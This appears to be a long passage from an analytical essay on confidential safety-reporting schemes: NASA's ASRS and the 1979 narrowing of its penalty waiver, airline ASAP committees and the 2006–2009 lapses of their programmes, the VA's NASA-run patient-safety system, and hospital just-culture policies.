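Burton's subcommittee questioned Bond on 3 April and found his answers unsatisfactory. It asked him to return and answer a longer list of questions, including how much information the FAA was prepared to lose. Critics also said he had skipped the public notice and comment that the law requires for new rules. The second hearing never took place. On 30 April Bond offered to wait until 1 July and to work out the terms with the ASRS advisory subcommittee.

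The result, which the FAA published in June 1979, kept a waiver but took away most of its breadth:

| | From April 1976 | Bond's plan | From July 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who avoids a penalty | Everyone involved, whoever reported | Nobody | Only the person who reported |
| Deadline for the report | 5 days | None | 10 days |
| Who shows that a report exists | NASA, when the FAA asks | Nobody needs to | The reporter, with a stamped receipt |
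| Can the FAA record a violation? | No, it stops investigating | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of an earlier violation | None | None | No waiver |
| Can the FAA use the report as evidence? | No | No | No, now by regulation |

The FAA denied the waiver to anyone it had found in violation since its programme began in 1975, so a single finding disqualified a person permanently. The FAA later shortened the period it looked back over to five years.

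The compromise also made the ban on using reports a regulation, while the waiver stayed in the circular. It helped the FAA's inspectors too, because under the old rules a matching report in NASA's file ended an investigation they might have spent weeks on.

Reynard wrote years later that keeping the broad waiver would probably have ended the scheme, because the FAA could not have gone on defending it. He thought the narrower waiver turned a short experiment into a lasting programme. He also thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without any waiver of penalties, but not without the ban on using reports. Nobody has tested that on the ASRS, which has always had some kind of waiver.

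### Reporting after July 1979

Monthly counts from before and after July 1979 would be the best evidence of what the narrower waiver did, but NASA's chart of monthly reports begins in January 1981. Running totals give a rougher answer. The FAA counted over 17,000 reports by June 1979, and Finlayson and Ims, who finished writing in January 1983, counted over 32,000. For later years, CALLBACK printed the figures for March 1996, and Corrie (1997), in *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, put the annual total at about 32,000. Converted into monthly averages, these become:

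| Period | Reports a month |
|---|---|
| Mid-April to mid-July 1976 | About 490 |
| April 1976 to June 1979 | About 450 |
| June 1979 to late 1982 | About 350 to 400 |
| March 1996 | 2,568 |
| 1997 | About 2,700 |

Reporting therefore seems to have fallen by between a tenth and a quarter in the first years of the narrower waiver. The number of separate events reported may have fallen further, because one report had protected a whole crew under the old rules, but now each member had to file. NASA (1980) noted that the change had led several people to report the same occurrence, so a fair comparison would count their reports as one event.

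Other events in those years could also have affected the number of reports. In August 1981 the US government dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, and airlines cut flights for a time, which could have reduced reporting. NASA's safety bulletin, *Callback*, could have increased it. According to the magazine Flying, NASA began publishing the bulletin in July 1979. It showed reporters each month what NASA was doing with their accounts, and Reynard thought that most would stop writing if they saw no results. The fall in reports is consistent with the warnings of Bond's critics, but it was much smaller than the collapse they predicted and may have had other causes.

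By 1997 the ASRS was receiving about six times as many reports as in 1979, so a large reporting system clearly does not need to give immunity to everyone involved. The growth is much weaker evidence about a system with no immunity, because the person who filed could still avoid a penalty, which gave every pilot who made a mistake a reason to file. Air traffic also grew, but by far less than sixfold. Airlines forward copies of reports from their own programmes (NASA, 2008), which inflates recent totals but probably explains less of the growth before 1997.

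The totals also don't show how much the mix of reporters changed. Of the first 14,000 or so reports, 47.5% came from pilots and 44.5% from air traffic controllers. At 5,500 reports a year, that is about 220 a month from pilots and 200 a month from controllers. In March 1996, pilots sent 2,452 reports and controllers sent 83. If that month was typical, pilots were reporting more than eleven times as often as in the 1970s, and controllers less than half as often.

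The June 1979 circular excludes controllers from its waiver and leaves their treatment to internal FAA directives. John Leyden, the president of their union, had warned Congress that controllers would be very reluctant to report candidly if doing so could implicate colleagues or pilots. The decline fits his warning, but it also fits the mass dismissal of 1981, which removed most of the people who had been reporting and left their replacements working for an employer that had just punished dissent.

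Controllers' reports rose again after the FAA gave them a separate scheme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program. NASA began to process copies of the program's reports in November 2009, and *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012) found that they were far more numerous, candid and detailed than those controllers had sent before. Controllers evidently had plenty to report in the years when they seldom wrote to NASA, so its system had been missing most of what they knew even though the total number of reports looked healthy.

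## Airline programmes in which the employer sits in judgment

Airlines had been running programmes much like the controllers' since 1994, when American Airlines started the first one for its pilots. In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), staff report to the airline, and a committee of representatives from the airline, the FAA and usually the union decides how to respond. The employer, which could dismiss the reporter, reads the report and helps to judge it. But the airline can also fix the hazards it learns about, for example by rewriting a confusing checklist, whereas NASA can only warn others about them.

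The FAA published its first guidance on these programmes in 1997, after several trials, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009). The current guidance is the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), advisory circular AC 120-66C. Like the circular on reports to NASA, it does not have the force of law, and airlines join the programmes voluntarily. In January 2009, 73 airlines had 172 agreements, according to an audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009).

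### The agreement and the committee

An airline sets up a programme by signing a memorandum of understanding with the FAA and with the union, if there is one. The FAA provides a template and turns down agreements that depart from its circular. Pilots, mechanics and flight attendants can have separate agreements, so one group may have a programme while another doesn't. Any party can leave at any time for any reason, but reports already in progress keep their protection.

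Suppose a first officer sets the wrong altitude in the autopilot, and the captain notices after the aircraft has climbed 400 feet too high. The first officer reports the error to the programme's manager, who works for the airline or for a contractor and may remove her name before passing the report to an event review committee. The committee consists of an airline manager, a union representative and an FAA inspector. At some airlines the person who takes in the reports is also the company's member of the committee, which the FAA calls "not ideal" but allows.

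The committee may interview her before deciding by consensus whether to accept the report and what to do about the mistake. Each member must find the decision acceptable, even if they would have chosen a different one, and their superiors are not supposed to interfere. If the three cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides. Neither the airline's member nor the union's member can therefore decide alone whether the report is accepted.

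Section 320 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 now requires the committee to presume that a voluntary safety report qualifies unless there is a reason to reject it.

Once the committee accepts the first officer's report, the FAA takes no action against her. Until October 2015 it could still take administrative action, such as sending a warning letter. The committee may require training, counselling or mentoring, and the airline should keep this out of her personnel file and official training record. If she doesn't complete it satisfactorily, the committee withdraws its acceptance and the FAA inspector refers the event for investigation.

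The Air Line Pilots Association told the Inspector General that many pilots regard extra simulator sessions and check rides, which test their flying, as punitive. Their view is understandable, because the first officer loses her protection if she refuses the training. But she keeps her licence and has no violation on her record, a better result than she would get under the NASA waiver.

Her report might also show that the captain broke a rule. Under NASA's rules before 1979, her report would have protected him automatically. An ASAP committee can instead invite him to file his own, and if he doesn't, the FAA inspector refers his possible violation for investigation.

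### Reports that the committee rejects

The FAA lists the grounds for rejection in its circular, and the consequences differ:

| What the report describes | Does the committee reject it? | Who may use it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Possible crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or intentional falsification (the "Big Five") | Yes | The FAA may use all of it as evidence and may send it to the police; the airline may use it for discipline |
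| An intentional or reckless violation | Yes | The FAA may use the basic facts to start its own investigation; the airline may not use the report |
| Something the employee did outside the job | Yes | As for an intentional violation |
| A repeat of a problem that the committee has already tried to correct | It may | As for an intentional violation |

The "basic facts" include the date, the flight number and the apparent violation, which are usually enough for an investigator to find the radar recording. A pilot who reports having flown after drinking is far worse off, because the confession itself becomes evidence. If investigators conclude that none of the Big Five was involved, the report goes back to the committee, but by then the FAA's investigators may already have used everything in it.

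### How the committee decides that an act was intentional

A death in 2006 showed how much the decision to accept a report can depend on who makes it. On 16 January, a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, was killed while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. The pilots reported the accident to their airline's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) within 24 hours. The programme's committee accepted the report because it found no intentional disregard for safety, but an FAA inspector disagreed and complained to the Inspector General.

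The auditors found that the FAA had never defined "intentional disregard for safety". Its 2002 circular gave only two examples, one of them a first officer who claimed to have inspected his aircraft but had not checked the top of the wing for ice. In surveys from 2005 to 2007, committee members said they had trouble interpreting the phrase. The FAA's member on the El Paso committee had once flown for the airline and did not see the report until the meeting, a week after the accident. He later gave the airline confidential information about the complaint.

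The committee's decision was defensible, though it looks bad. The NTSB found that poor training of contract mechanics had contributed to the accident, as had the airport's failure to publicise its ban on running engines above idle near the terminal. Pilots cannot deliberately break a rule that nobody has told them about. But the inspector also complained that the pilots had ignored approved procedures for oil leaks. The pilots received warning letters for careless operation, and FAA investigators recommended a $55,000 penalty against the airline.

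The auditors wanted the FAA to exclude accidents, as NASA does, because investigators examine them anyway. The 2020 list of exclusions still does not mention accidents, but it does contain the missing definitions. An act is intentional if the person knows that a rule or law forbids it, and reckless if it shows "a gross disregard for, or deliberate indifference to, safety". A narrow exception covers a pilot who breaks a rule to deal with an emergency in flight.

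These definitions depend on what the person knew, whereas courts apply a different test to NASA's waiver. Captain Ferguson, who landed at the wrong Wyoming airport, lost the waiver because he had chosen not to use the radio aids. An ASAP committee could not find that he landed there intentionally, since he believed he was at Sheridan, but it would have to decide whether ignoring the aids was reckless.

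There is usually little other evidence of what a reporter knew, so the committee depends heavily on what the reporter writes and says. A pilot who admits knowingly exceeding a limit to save time gives the committee grounds to reject the report, but one who leaves out the motive may have it accepted. Lying is riskier, because intentional falsification is one of the Big Five and the committee can reopen a closed report if new evidence appears.

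An engineer who took a paid call knowing that the employer banned outside work would fail this test. The committee could also reject the report because the call was unrelated to the engineer's job.

### What the airline may do with evidence of its own

Late filing does not count against a sole-source report. If the FAA has other evidence, such as a controller's report, the committee may consider how long the person waited to file. The FAA can investigate in either case. But when the committee accepts the report, the inspector on the committee takes over the case, and the FAA takes no action against the employee.

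In the terms used for the pilot's altitude error, the FAA waives the sanction, but the airline accepts only a use restriction. It may not use the report or the committee's interviews to start or support discipline, except in Big Five cases. Under the FAA's circular, however, it may still discipline someone based on information it obtained independently.

If a controller or another crew told the airline about the climb, the first officer's chief pilot could therefore suspend her, even though the committee had accepted her report and the FAA had closed the matter. She might also wonder whether he had really found out that way, since one of his fellow managers had read her report. The airline knows how he found out, but she has no easy way to check.

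### How many people report

The FAA collects quarterly summaries from the programmes but withholds them from the public, so there is no public national count to compare with NASA's. The best public figures come from the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs ASAPs for charter and business-jet operators. According to its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* (2025), it received 2,079 reports on 1,458 events in 2025. Reports outnumber events because several crew members may describe the same event.

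There were 760 reports on 432 events in the next six months, according to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2026 ACSF ASAP Mid-Year Review* (2026). Of these, 703 were sole-source, so the authorities apparently had no other evidence for more than nine reports in ten. The other 57 mostly concerned declared emergencies, deviations that the FAA already knew about, and "Brasher warnings", in which a controller tells a pilot of a possible violation. This strongly supports the design, although many of the 760 reports may describe nothing that anyone would have punished.

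Reporting is falling, with the 2026 figure 29% below the 1,072 reports the Foundation received from 292 members in the first half of 2025. AIN's *ACSF* (2025) describes a steady monthly decline during that earlier period, from 210 reports in January to 146 in June. The Foundation suggested seasonal effects, safer flying or better training as possible causes, but cautioned that staff might be taking part less. In its annual overview, it promised to watch for "Reporting Fatigue" and underreporting.

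AIN thought lower participation was the more likely cause, because NASA was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. There is some evidence against this. Events that the FAA could learn of without a report fell from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to below 30 a quarter. A pilot whom a controller has just warned has a strong reason to file, so the drop probably means that fewer of these events happened or that fewer operators were taking part. The Foundation's 2026 review does not give the number of members, so outsiders cannot rule out that fewer operators were taking part. The Foundation wrote that its data cannot yet show how much the actual risk has changed.

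### Whether outsiders can obtain the reports

Federal law lets the FAA withhold safety information that people give it voluntarily (49 U.S.C. § 40123, implemented by 14 CFR part 193). An FAA order applies this protection to ASAP reports, so a journalist who asks the FAA for a pilot's report should not get it. The 2018 Act limits the protection to reports that qualify, so a report that the committee rejects loses that protection.

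Part 193 restrains the FAA but does not bind a court in a private lawsuit. The Kentucky lawsuit in which a court released airline safety reports arose from the crash of Comair Flight 5191, which tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington in August 2006. The crash killed 49 of the 50 people on board. In late 2007, lawyers for the plaintiffs asked for Comair's ASAP reports, and Comair sought a protective order. In a letter to its pilots, which Diver Driver (2008) posted on a forum, the airline said disclosure would undermine the programme. According to AeroSafety World, the judge ruled against Comair because Congress could have protected the reports but never had.

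In a forum exchange with skywatch (2008), a user who appears to have flown for Comair wrote that he had been filing NASA forms ever since the ruling. This is a single anonymous remark, but the choice makes sense, because NASA destroys the original reports and the airline keeps them. The Flight Safety Foundation (an industry body) and others estimated that about 98% of voluntarily disclosed information would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. Nobody has tested that figure, and a lawsuit against an airline is a weaker threat to a pilot than prosecution.

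Congress did not respond by creating a courtroom privilege in section 320. A plaintiff's lawyer could still make the request that Comair's opponents made, and the airline would need another ground for refusing it.

### Why four pilot programmes lapsed

Between 2006 and 2008, pilots at four US airlines lost their programmes in disputes over discipline.

| Airline | Pilots' programme stopped | Programme returned |
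|---|---|---|
| Delta | November or December 2006 | January 2009 |
| American | 13 October 2008 | March 2009 |
| Comair | October 2008 | Still out in February 2009 |
| US Airways | Late 2008 | March 2009 |

The dispute at American Airlines is the best documented. Its agreement was due to expire in January 2008, and the FAA extended it several times while the two sides negotiated. In April, ISHN reported that the pilots' union, the Allied Pilots Association, wanted more protection for pilots who reported. In *Much-lauded American Airlines safety program likely ends next month*, Banstetter described the union's complaint that the company had disciplined pilots unfairly, even over incidents the programme had accepted. The company answered that the programme worked well, but offered to have teams review every event and to drop discipline for lapses that did not involve reckless behaviour.

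On paper, that offer gave the union most of what it wanted. But it would have let someone decide that a pilot had been reckless, and the union didn't trust the airline to make that judgment. "We will not accept any process that labels our pilots as reckless," union official Kevin Cornwell said, according to NBC DFW. Airline officials accused the union of demanding unreasonable immunity. When the agreement expired, the union's leaders wrote in an email that management had lost its pilots' trust, according to a Star-Telegram story that Minuteman reposted as *American Airlines safety program ends amid bickering with pilots*.

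The press accounts describe no individual case of a pilot whom American Airlines punished after a report, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happened or whether the airline had independent evidence. The dispute also had other causes, including contract talks that had dragged on since 2006. AeroSafety World (2008) traced the bad feeling to the pay cuts that unions accepted after the attacks of September 2001 and to executive bonuses revealed later. Its editor also quoted a friend at the airline who blamed both sides. In such a dispute, a union might use a safety programme as leverage, and management might be careless about how its discipline looked.

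Pilots at Delta and Comair belonged to a different union, the Air Line Pilots Association, but the complaint was much the same. Union leaders accused airlines of breaking their word and punishing pilots who disclosed problems, according to the USA Today article that E1Out (2008) reposted. The airlines insisted they had treated employees fairly.

Nobody published how many reports the airlines lost. American's pilots could still write to the company's safety department or to NASA, and the airline planned a confidential hotline. Pilots who used the hotline would have had neither a union representative reading their reports nor the FAA's promise to take no action. Flight attendants and ground workers kept their programmes. NASA's database cannot show whether American's pilots wrote to NASA instead, because analysts remove the airline's name. Confidentiality rules kept even the Inspector General's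 auditors from seeing the airlines' ASAP data.

Delta's programme returned first. According to Delta Air Lines' *Delta Reinstates Pilot Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009), the airline and its pilots signed a new agreement that copied the one at Northwest, which Delta had just merged with. The FAA publicly urged American and US Airways to do the same, as ATC Network's *FAA Welcomes Return of Deltas Aviation Safety Action Program* records. US Airways followed in March, a week before American's union reached an agreement. According to FlightGlobal, the union told its members that the deal had "the protections needed by the pilots" as well as what the airline required. The Flight Safety Foundation welcomed the return of "the last big program" in *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009).

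The lapses at American, Comair and US Airways came when their agreements were due for renewal, which the FAA then required every two years. Billy Nolen, who managed flight safety at American, told AeroSafety World that the problems probably would not have arisen without this rule. Rory Kay, the Air Line Pilots Association's safety chairman, wanted to keep some kind of renewal because people leave and trust has to be rebuilt with their successors. The FAA has since made all programmes continuous, with a review every two years. A union can still withdraw, but it must now decide to do so, whereas before it could let the agreement lapse by not signing the renewal.

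### What the pilots thought the airline had promised

Much of the trouble arose because pilots believed they had more protection than the airline's promise not to use a report gave them. Officials reinforced that belief in January 2009, when the NTSB welcomed Delta's return to ASAP by stating that employees who report "receive immunity from disciplinary action", according to AviationPros' *NTSB Pleased With Delta's Decision to Reinstate ASAP* (2009). Four months later the Inspector General criticised committees for treating ASAP as an amnesty and noted that pilots and airlines disagreed about discipline based on independent evidence. The 2020 circular settles that disagreement in the airlines' favour. A pilot who had believed the NTSB's description would reasonably have felt cheated when the airline suspended a colleague who had reported.

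The FAA's seat on the committee does not solve this problem, because the inspector can overrule the airline on whether to accept a report but has no authority over who keeps a job. If an airline punishes reporters, the FAA can withdraw from the agreement, but that would also end the programme for everyone the airline had treated fairly.

The union can also withdraw, a blunt remedy it has used more than once. Comair's mechanics had an ASAP from 2008, but their union pulled out in 2010, saying that the company punished workers for reporting maintenance problems, according to IAM's *District 142 Pulls Out of Flawed Comair ASAP Program*. The union had already complained to Comair and the FAA for months. Comair replied that it supported the programme and would work on the union's concerns, according to AviationPros' *Comair Mechanics Withdraw From Safety Program*. The withdrawal did not directly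 help mechanics whom the company had already disciplined, and the others lost their protection for future reports.

A contract can give an individual pilot more recourse. The Allied Pilots Association's *2023 Tentative Agreement* (2023) with American lists a revised ASAP letter among the documents that make up the pilots' contract, which also has sections on discipline, grievances and appeals. A pilot who believes the airline broke a promise in such a letter may be able to take the dispute to an arbitrator without persuading the union to leave the programme.

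## The veterans' hospitals that copied NASA's system

An airline that receives a safety report can fix the hazard or punish the reporter, but NASA can do neither. In 2002 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs more than 150 medical facilities for former members of the armed forces, began to offer its staff a choice between these two kinds of channel. A nurse who had made a mistake could report it to her own hospital or to a new system that NASA ran on the model of the ASRS. Nobody planned this as an experiment, and the two channels differed in several ways, but it is probably the closest thing to a test of NASA's design outside aviation.

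### What NASA copied from aviation and what it left out

The VA formed an expert panel on patient safety in 1997 and set up its National Center for Patient Safety two years later. According to NASA, the VA wanted an "honest broker" to help build a confidential reporting system, and the two agencies signed an agreement in May 2000. Nextgov's *VA targets safer medical care* (2000) reported that the VA would pay NASA $8.2 million to develop a prototype by 2003. The Patient Safety Reporting System opened to hospitals nationwide in April 2002.

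Linda Connell, who directed the ASRS, also ran the new system. Her slides for VA staff, *PSRS Overview* (Connell, 2002), described a scheme that closely followed the original. NASA would again return the identification strip, keep no record of the reporter's name and de-identify each report, now removing the hospital's name too. It also planned an executive committee with seats for unions, doctors, nurses and safety staff, like the advisory subcommittee that had helped win over pilots and controllers in 1976.

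The VA promised not to use a report, or information derived from it, in "any disciplinary or other adverse action". This promise went further than the FAA's restriction on using reports because it bound the reporter's employer.

However, Connell's list of principles did not include a waiver of sanction. A pilot can use the returned strip to avoid a suspension even if radar detected his violation, but a nurse could use hers only to prove that she had written to NASA. If her hospital found the mistake in a patient's chart, the strip would not limit how it could discipline her.

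On paper, she hardly needed a waiver. According to the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *VA's Approach to Patient Safety*, only intentionally unsafe acts can lead to blame and punishment. But this policy protects staff who make honest mistakes whether or not anyone reports them, so it gives staff no reason to report.

### One near miss, two receivers

In a sample report on Connell's slides, a patient asked for pain relief about five hours after an operation. The order was for 2 mg of morphine, but the pharmacy had run out of 2 mg doses and sent 4 mg doses with a note to throw half away. The person at the bedside, probably a nurse, had not seen the note but noticed the double dose just in time.

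If she wrote to NASA, it would handle her report much as it handles a pilot's. According to NASA's *What is the PSRS?*, analysts who consider a danger serious send a bulletin or notice to the whole system without identifying the source. NASA also printed excerpts from reports in the Patient Safety Reporting System's newsletter, *FEEDBACK*. A 2005 excerpt described a ward where staffing had fallen below the approved minimum. The reporter told an analyst that this happened at least once a month and that patients noticed and became more aggressive.

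Any VA hospital could learn from that warning, but the VA could not tell from it which ward needed more staff. NASA can tell Los Angeles airport about its own taxiway markings without identifying the reporter, because thousands of pilots use the airport. Only a handful of people work a given shift on a ward, so naming the ward would have come close to naming the reporter.

If the nurse reported to her hospital instead, her report would go to its patient safety manager, a hospital employee. Managers score each event for severity and probability, and a high score leads to a root cause analysis. A team, usually of five to seven staff from different professions, then has 45 days to work out why the event happened and how to prevent another, according to *VA Patient Safety Program* (2004), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. In the morphine case, the team might ask why the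 pharmacy relied on a note and why the note never reached the bedside. The team could then change how that pharmacy worked, which NASA could not do.

The fixes were often weak, though. The national center rated a sample of the hospitals' planned actions from October 2004 to June 2008 as 52% weaker, 25% intermediate and 23% stronger, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration's National Patient Safety Program* (2009).

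Managers also enter events in a national database, which holds no names of patients or staff. De-identification caused trouble here too, as VA headquarters and oversight bodies complained that they could not easily trace events, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, to particular hospitals. Some managers kept a second set of records with the details the database left out. The Inspector General suggested adding patient and hospital identifiers, but the center's staff insisted they did not need patients' details and that reporters' identities had to stay confidential to prevent repercussions.

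VA staff had a legal protection that Comair's pilots lacked when a court released the pilots' safety reports. A federal statute, 38 U.S.C. 5705, makes the VA's quality-assurance records, including root cause analyses, confidential and privileged. According to NASA's form, the statute also covered reports submitted to NASA.

### What the VA counts as intentional

The VA does not describe itself as "blame free". A glossary from the VA National Center for Patient Safety lists four kinds of intentionally unsafe act: crimes, deliberately unsafe acts, abuse of patients, and acts connected with a provider's abuse of alcohol or drugs. Hospitals handle these through an administrative investigation or another official channel. If a root cause team suspects a crime, it refers the matter to the hospital's director.

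Despite its name, the category includes some unintended mistakes. If a nurse who has been drinking misreads a label and gives the wrong drug, the event falls outside the safety programme. An older version of the glossary, on the Department of Veterans Affairs website in January 2009, included "alleged or suspected" patient abuse, so an accusation of abuse was enough to exclude an event.

The VA's leaders also made an exception that the policy does not mention. They told GAO that a pattern of errors calls for discipline, such as when a nurse hands out the wrong medicine three times in a month. This is reasonable, since patients need protection from someone who keeps making the same mistake, but it gives a nurse who has already reported two errors a good reason to hide the third.

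NASA does not accept reports of criminal acts, and it decides case by case whether to accept reports of other intentionally unsafe acts, depending on state and federal law. A person who has knowingly broken a rule therefore cannot be sure in advance whether NASA will accept the report.

### About 750 reports in six years

VA staff sent NASA about 750 reports in fiscal years 2002 to 2007, between 84 and 196 a year. The Inspector General put the cost at more than $11 million, or roughly $15,000 a report. The ASRS received nearly twice as many reports in its first three months.

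The internal system took in several hundred reports for every one that went to NASA, by either of two counts. The Inspector General counted more than 400,000 events that hospitals had grouped for review, such as falls and missing patients, and another 154,000 safety reports or close calls since 2000. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Confidential Reporting Systems*, archived in January 2009, gives 427,900 safety reports and 14,700 root cause analyses, so the two sources evidently counted differently.

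The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *About the National Center for Patient Safety*, as archived in December 2020, gives a combined total of over a million. The VA had probably passed that number years earlier, because the page describes the system as 13 years old, which suggests the text dates from around 2013.

The comparison makes the internal system look somewhat better than it was. Under VA policy, staff were expected to report adverse events and close calls to their hospital, although the Inspector General found that those who did not generally faced no consequences. Many entries record routine events such as falls, which a hospital would know about anyway. Even a large total may leave out most errors. The Inspector General cited an estimate by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement that only 10 to 20% of errors are ever reported.

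Even so, 125 reports a year from a workforce of about 193,000 is very few. Lack of awareness explains only part of this, since GAO found that about half of the doctors and nurses it interviewed knew of the NASA system. The lack of a waiver is a plausible reason, because many pilots report to NASA to protect their certificates, and nurses gained no comparable protection. Staff who trusted their hospital could also report there and perhaps see the problem fixed, while those who didn't trust it had little to gain from reporting at all unless they wanted to warn others. Nobody surveyed VA staff about which of these reasons mattered most.

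The center's director defended the NASA system as a "safety valve" for people who would not otherwise report. The Inspector General replied that such people could use several hotlines, including its own. But the Inspector General's hotline exists to receive reports of suspected wrongdoing, so it is a weak substitute for the NASA system when a nurse has nearly given a double dose of morphine.

The number of sole-source reports among the 750 would be a better measure of the system's value, but the Inspector General did not give it. The VA could not easily have worked it out, because NASA had removed the details needed to match a report with the hospital's records. A scheme for AI staff to report foreign approaches would probably receive few reports too, so its sponsors would need a way to judge their value other than cost per report.

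The VA's website still listed the system in January 2009. That June, the Inspector General suggested that the VA consider eliminating it, though this was not one of the review's three formal recommendations. A version of the page archived in 2020 mentions only the VA's internal system. NASA's *Patient Safety Reporting System* now offers the service to private and federal hospitals by prior arrangement, but does not name the VA as a partner. Neither agency appears to have published a closing date or a reason, so it is unclear whether the low count ended the system.

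### What staff told auditors at four hospitals

GAO auditors looked more closely at why VA staff did or did not report, studying four hospitals between November 2002 and August 2004. They privately interviewed 10 doctors and 10 nurses chosen at random at each hospital, plus an 11th doctor at one. They also spoke to more than a hundred other staff, from managers to maintenance workers, sat in on root cause meetings and followed a nurse on her rounds.

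Twenty clinicians are too few to represent a hospital, as GAO acknowledged. The VA had also recommended three of the four hospitals as well managed, so the results may be more favorable than the VA's average.

Of the 81 clinicians, 78% knew what a root cause analysis was and 35% had taken part in one. Three-quarters knew what a close call was. These figures are generous because they include clinicians who recognised a term only after an interviewer explained it.

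The auditors also rated each interview for trust among staff and comfort in reporting. They ranked all the clinicians together and averaged the ranks for each hospital, so a typical hospital would score about 40:

| Hospital | Comfort in reporting | Trust among staff | Knowledge of close calls and the NASA system | Root cause analyses, 2000–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.5 | 28.8 | 38.5 | 54 |
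| B | 49.4 | 44.4 | 49.2 | 38 |
| C | 43.6 | 46.3 | 42.7 | 34 |
| D | 41.7 | 41.7 | 26.3 | 23 |

Hospital A carried out the most root cause analyses, but its staff were the least comfortable reporting. Many feared punishment, and one spoke of "a culture of back-stabbing". Ranking the hospitals by number of investigations would have put A first and missed its main weakness. Staff at A were less comfortable reporting than staff at each of the other hospitals, and trusted one another less than staff at B and C did. These differences were statistically significant, though some met only a looser threshold than the usual 5%. Staff at Hospital D trusted one another about as much as staff at B and C did, but the manager in charge of its safety managers did not know that the VA required staff to report close calls.

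The VA expected that taking part in a root cause analysis would persuade staff that the hospital no longer looked for someone to blame. At one hospital with low trust, only 5 of the 20 clinicians had a positive view of reporting, and all five had good experiences with these analyses. The experience may have won them over, or people who already trusted the hospital may have been more willing to take part.

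Fear of punishment was only one of the barriers staff described. Some saw little value in reporting, did not know how to do it or had no time. Others worried that colleagues would shame them or had never heard of the confidential option. One nurse said that managers had transferred staff who reported adverse events. GAO did not say whether it had checked her account. However, a hospital can present a transfer as an ordinary staffing decision, which makes a promise not to discipline reporters hard to enforce. Another nurse said that writing up a colleague's close call would be "cruel" and that she would talk to the colleague instead. A promise not to punish reporters would not have addressed her concern, which was for her colleague.

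Managers could also reject a report. One doctor took what he thought was a close call to his chief of staff, who told him it was not one. The VA adopted its current reporting system in 2018 and now shares it with the military's hospitals (Defense Health Agency, *Patient Safety AMSUS*, 2024). The patient safety manager can still reject a report that they decide does not meet the VA's definition of an event or close call, according to a later review by the VA Office of Inspector General.

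Many staff never learned what came of their reports. Safety managers at only one of the four hospitals routinely told staff about the changes that followed. Staff also poorly understood the legal protection for reports. At one staff meeting, doctors asked whether a court could subpoena the forms, although a statute already protected the VA's quality-assurance records.

### Stories, coaching and cafeteria vouchers

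One hospital, apparently B, was much better at getting people to report. Its leaders held more than a hundred small staff meetings, where they described an air crash that killed 37 people after a first officer failed to challenge his captain's order to descend. They compared him to a nurse who doubts a doctor's order and says nothing. They told staff that questioning a superior was acceptable and necessary.

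Leaders at some of the hospitals also told stories about past cases. One described an employee who had reported failing to give a patient a drug. The leader had treated the omission as a fault in the system and had not dismissed the employee. Such a story can influence staff more than a written policy, because they hear what a manager did when he could have punished someone.

The same hospital gave a $4 cafeteria voucher for every close-call report, however trivial, and a plate of cookies to the unit with the best report of the month. One nurse earned a voucher by reporting that liquid Tylenol and concentrated potassium chloride, which can kill, were in the same drawer in similar packaging. The hospital had received few close-call reports before, but it received 240 in the next six months. That is more than NASA received from the entire VA in any year from 2002 to 2007.

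The meetings and the vouchers began at about the same time, so GAO could not separate their effects. Giving a voucher for every report may also have brought in trivial ones that made no patient safer. But each voucher was worth only $4, and the nurse who found the potassium chloride said she had reported it because she was a professional, not for the reward. Some staff had feared that colleagues would use the scheme to inform on one another, but they told the auditors that this had not happened. A quality manager at another hospital still thought rewards were improper because she did not want to reward people for almost making a mistake.

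## Just-culture policies in hospitals and the prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

The VA's leaders told auditors that they would discipline a nurse for repeated errors, although their written policy made no such exception. Many American hospitals try to make these judgments more predictable with a just-culture policy. Under such a policy, managers judge staff by their choices rather than the resulting harm, so they support people who made an error and punish those who were reckless. A nurse deciding whether to report what she did still has to guess how her manager will classify it.

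### How Marx and Reason drew the line

Just culture came to hospitals from aviation and other hazardous industries. The British psychologist James Reason argued in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, a chapter of a 1997 book on industrial accidents, that staff will not report errors unless they trust the organisation to be fair about blame. He opposed punishing every unsafe act, but he also opposed a blanket amnesty, because colleagues know who habitually bends the rules and resent seeing them get away with it. He estimated, from experience rather than a count, that at least 90% of unsafe acts deserve no blame.

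David Marx, an aircraft engineer who had retrained in law, adapted the idea for hospital executives in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001), which he wrote for a Columbia University project on blood-transfusion errors. Reason had used the term "just culture" four years earlier, in a chapter that also praised Marx's work on airline discipline, although the American Nurses Association's *Just Culture* credits Marx with inventing it.

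Marx argued against discipline based on outcomes. Until shortly before he wrote, Parkland Hospital in Dallas had given nurses points for each medication error. The type of error, the route and the class of drug together added between 4 and 17 points. The outcome then added 5 points if the patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died, and a nurse with more than 55 points could lose her job. The worst possible error therefore led to 22 points and a written warning if the patient was unharmed, while the mildest led to 74 points if the patient died.

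Marx described four kinds of conduct that people blame: human error, negligence, recklessness and the knowing violation of a rule. One event can involve several of them. In one of his examples, a hospital worker draws blood early in the morning from a patient who is annoyed by the bright lights. The worker quickly turns them off and labels the tubes at the nurses' station, although she knows the rule is to label them at the bedside. There she mistakes another patient's tube for one she drew from this patient. She has made an error, been negligent and knowingly broken a rule, but Marx did not consider her reckless because she saw no serious risk in what she did. He defined recklessness as the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and he knew of no organisation that would leave it unpunished.

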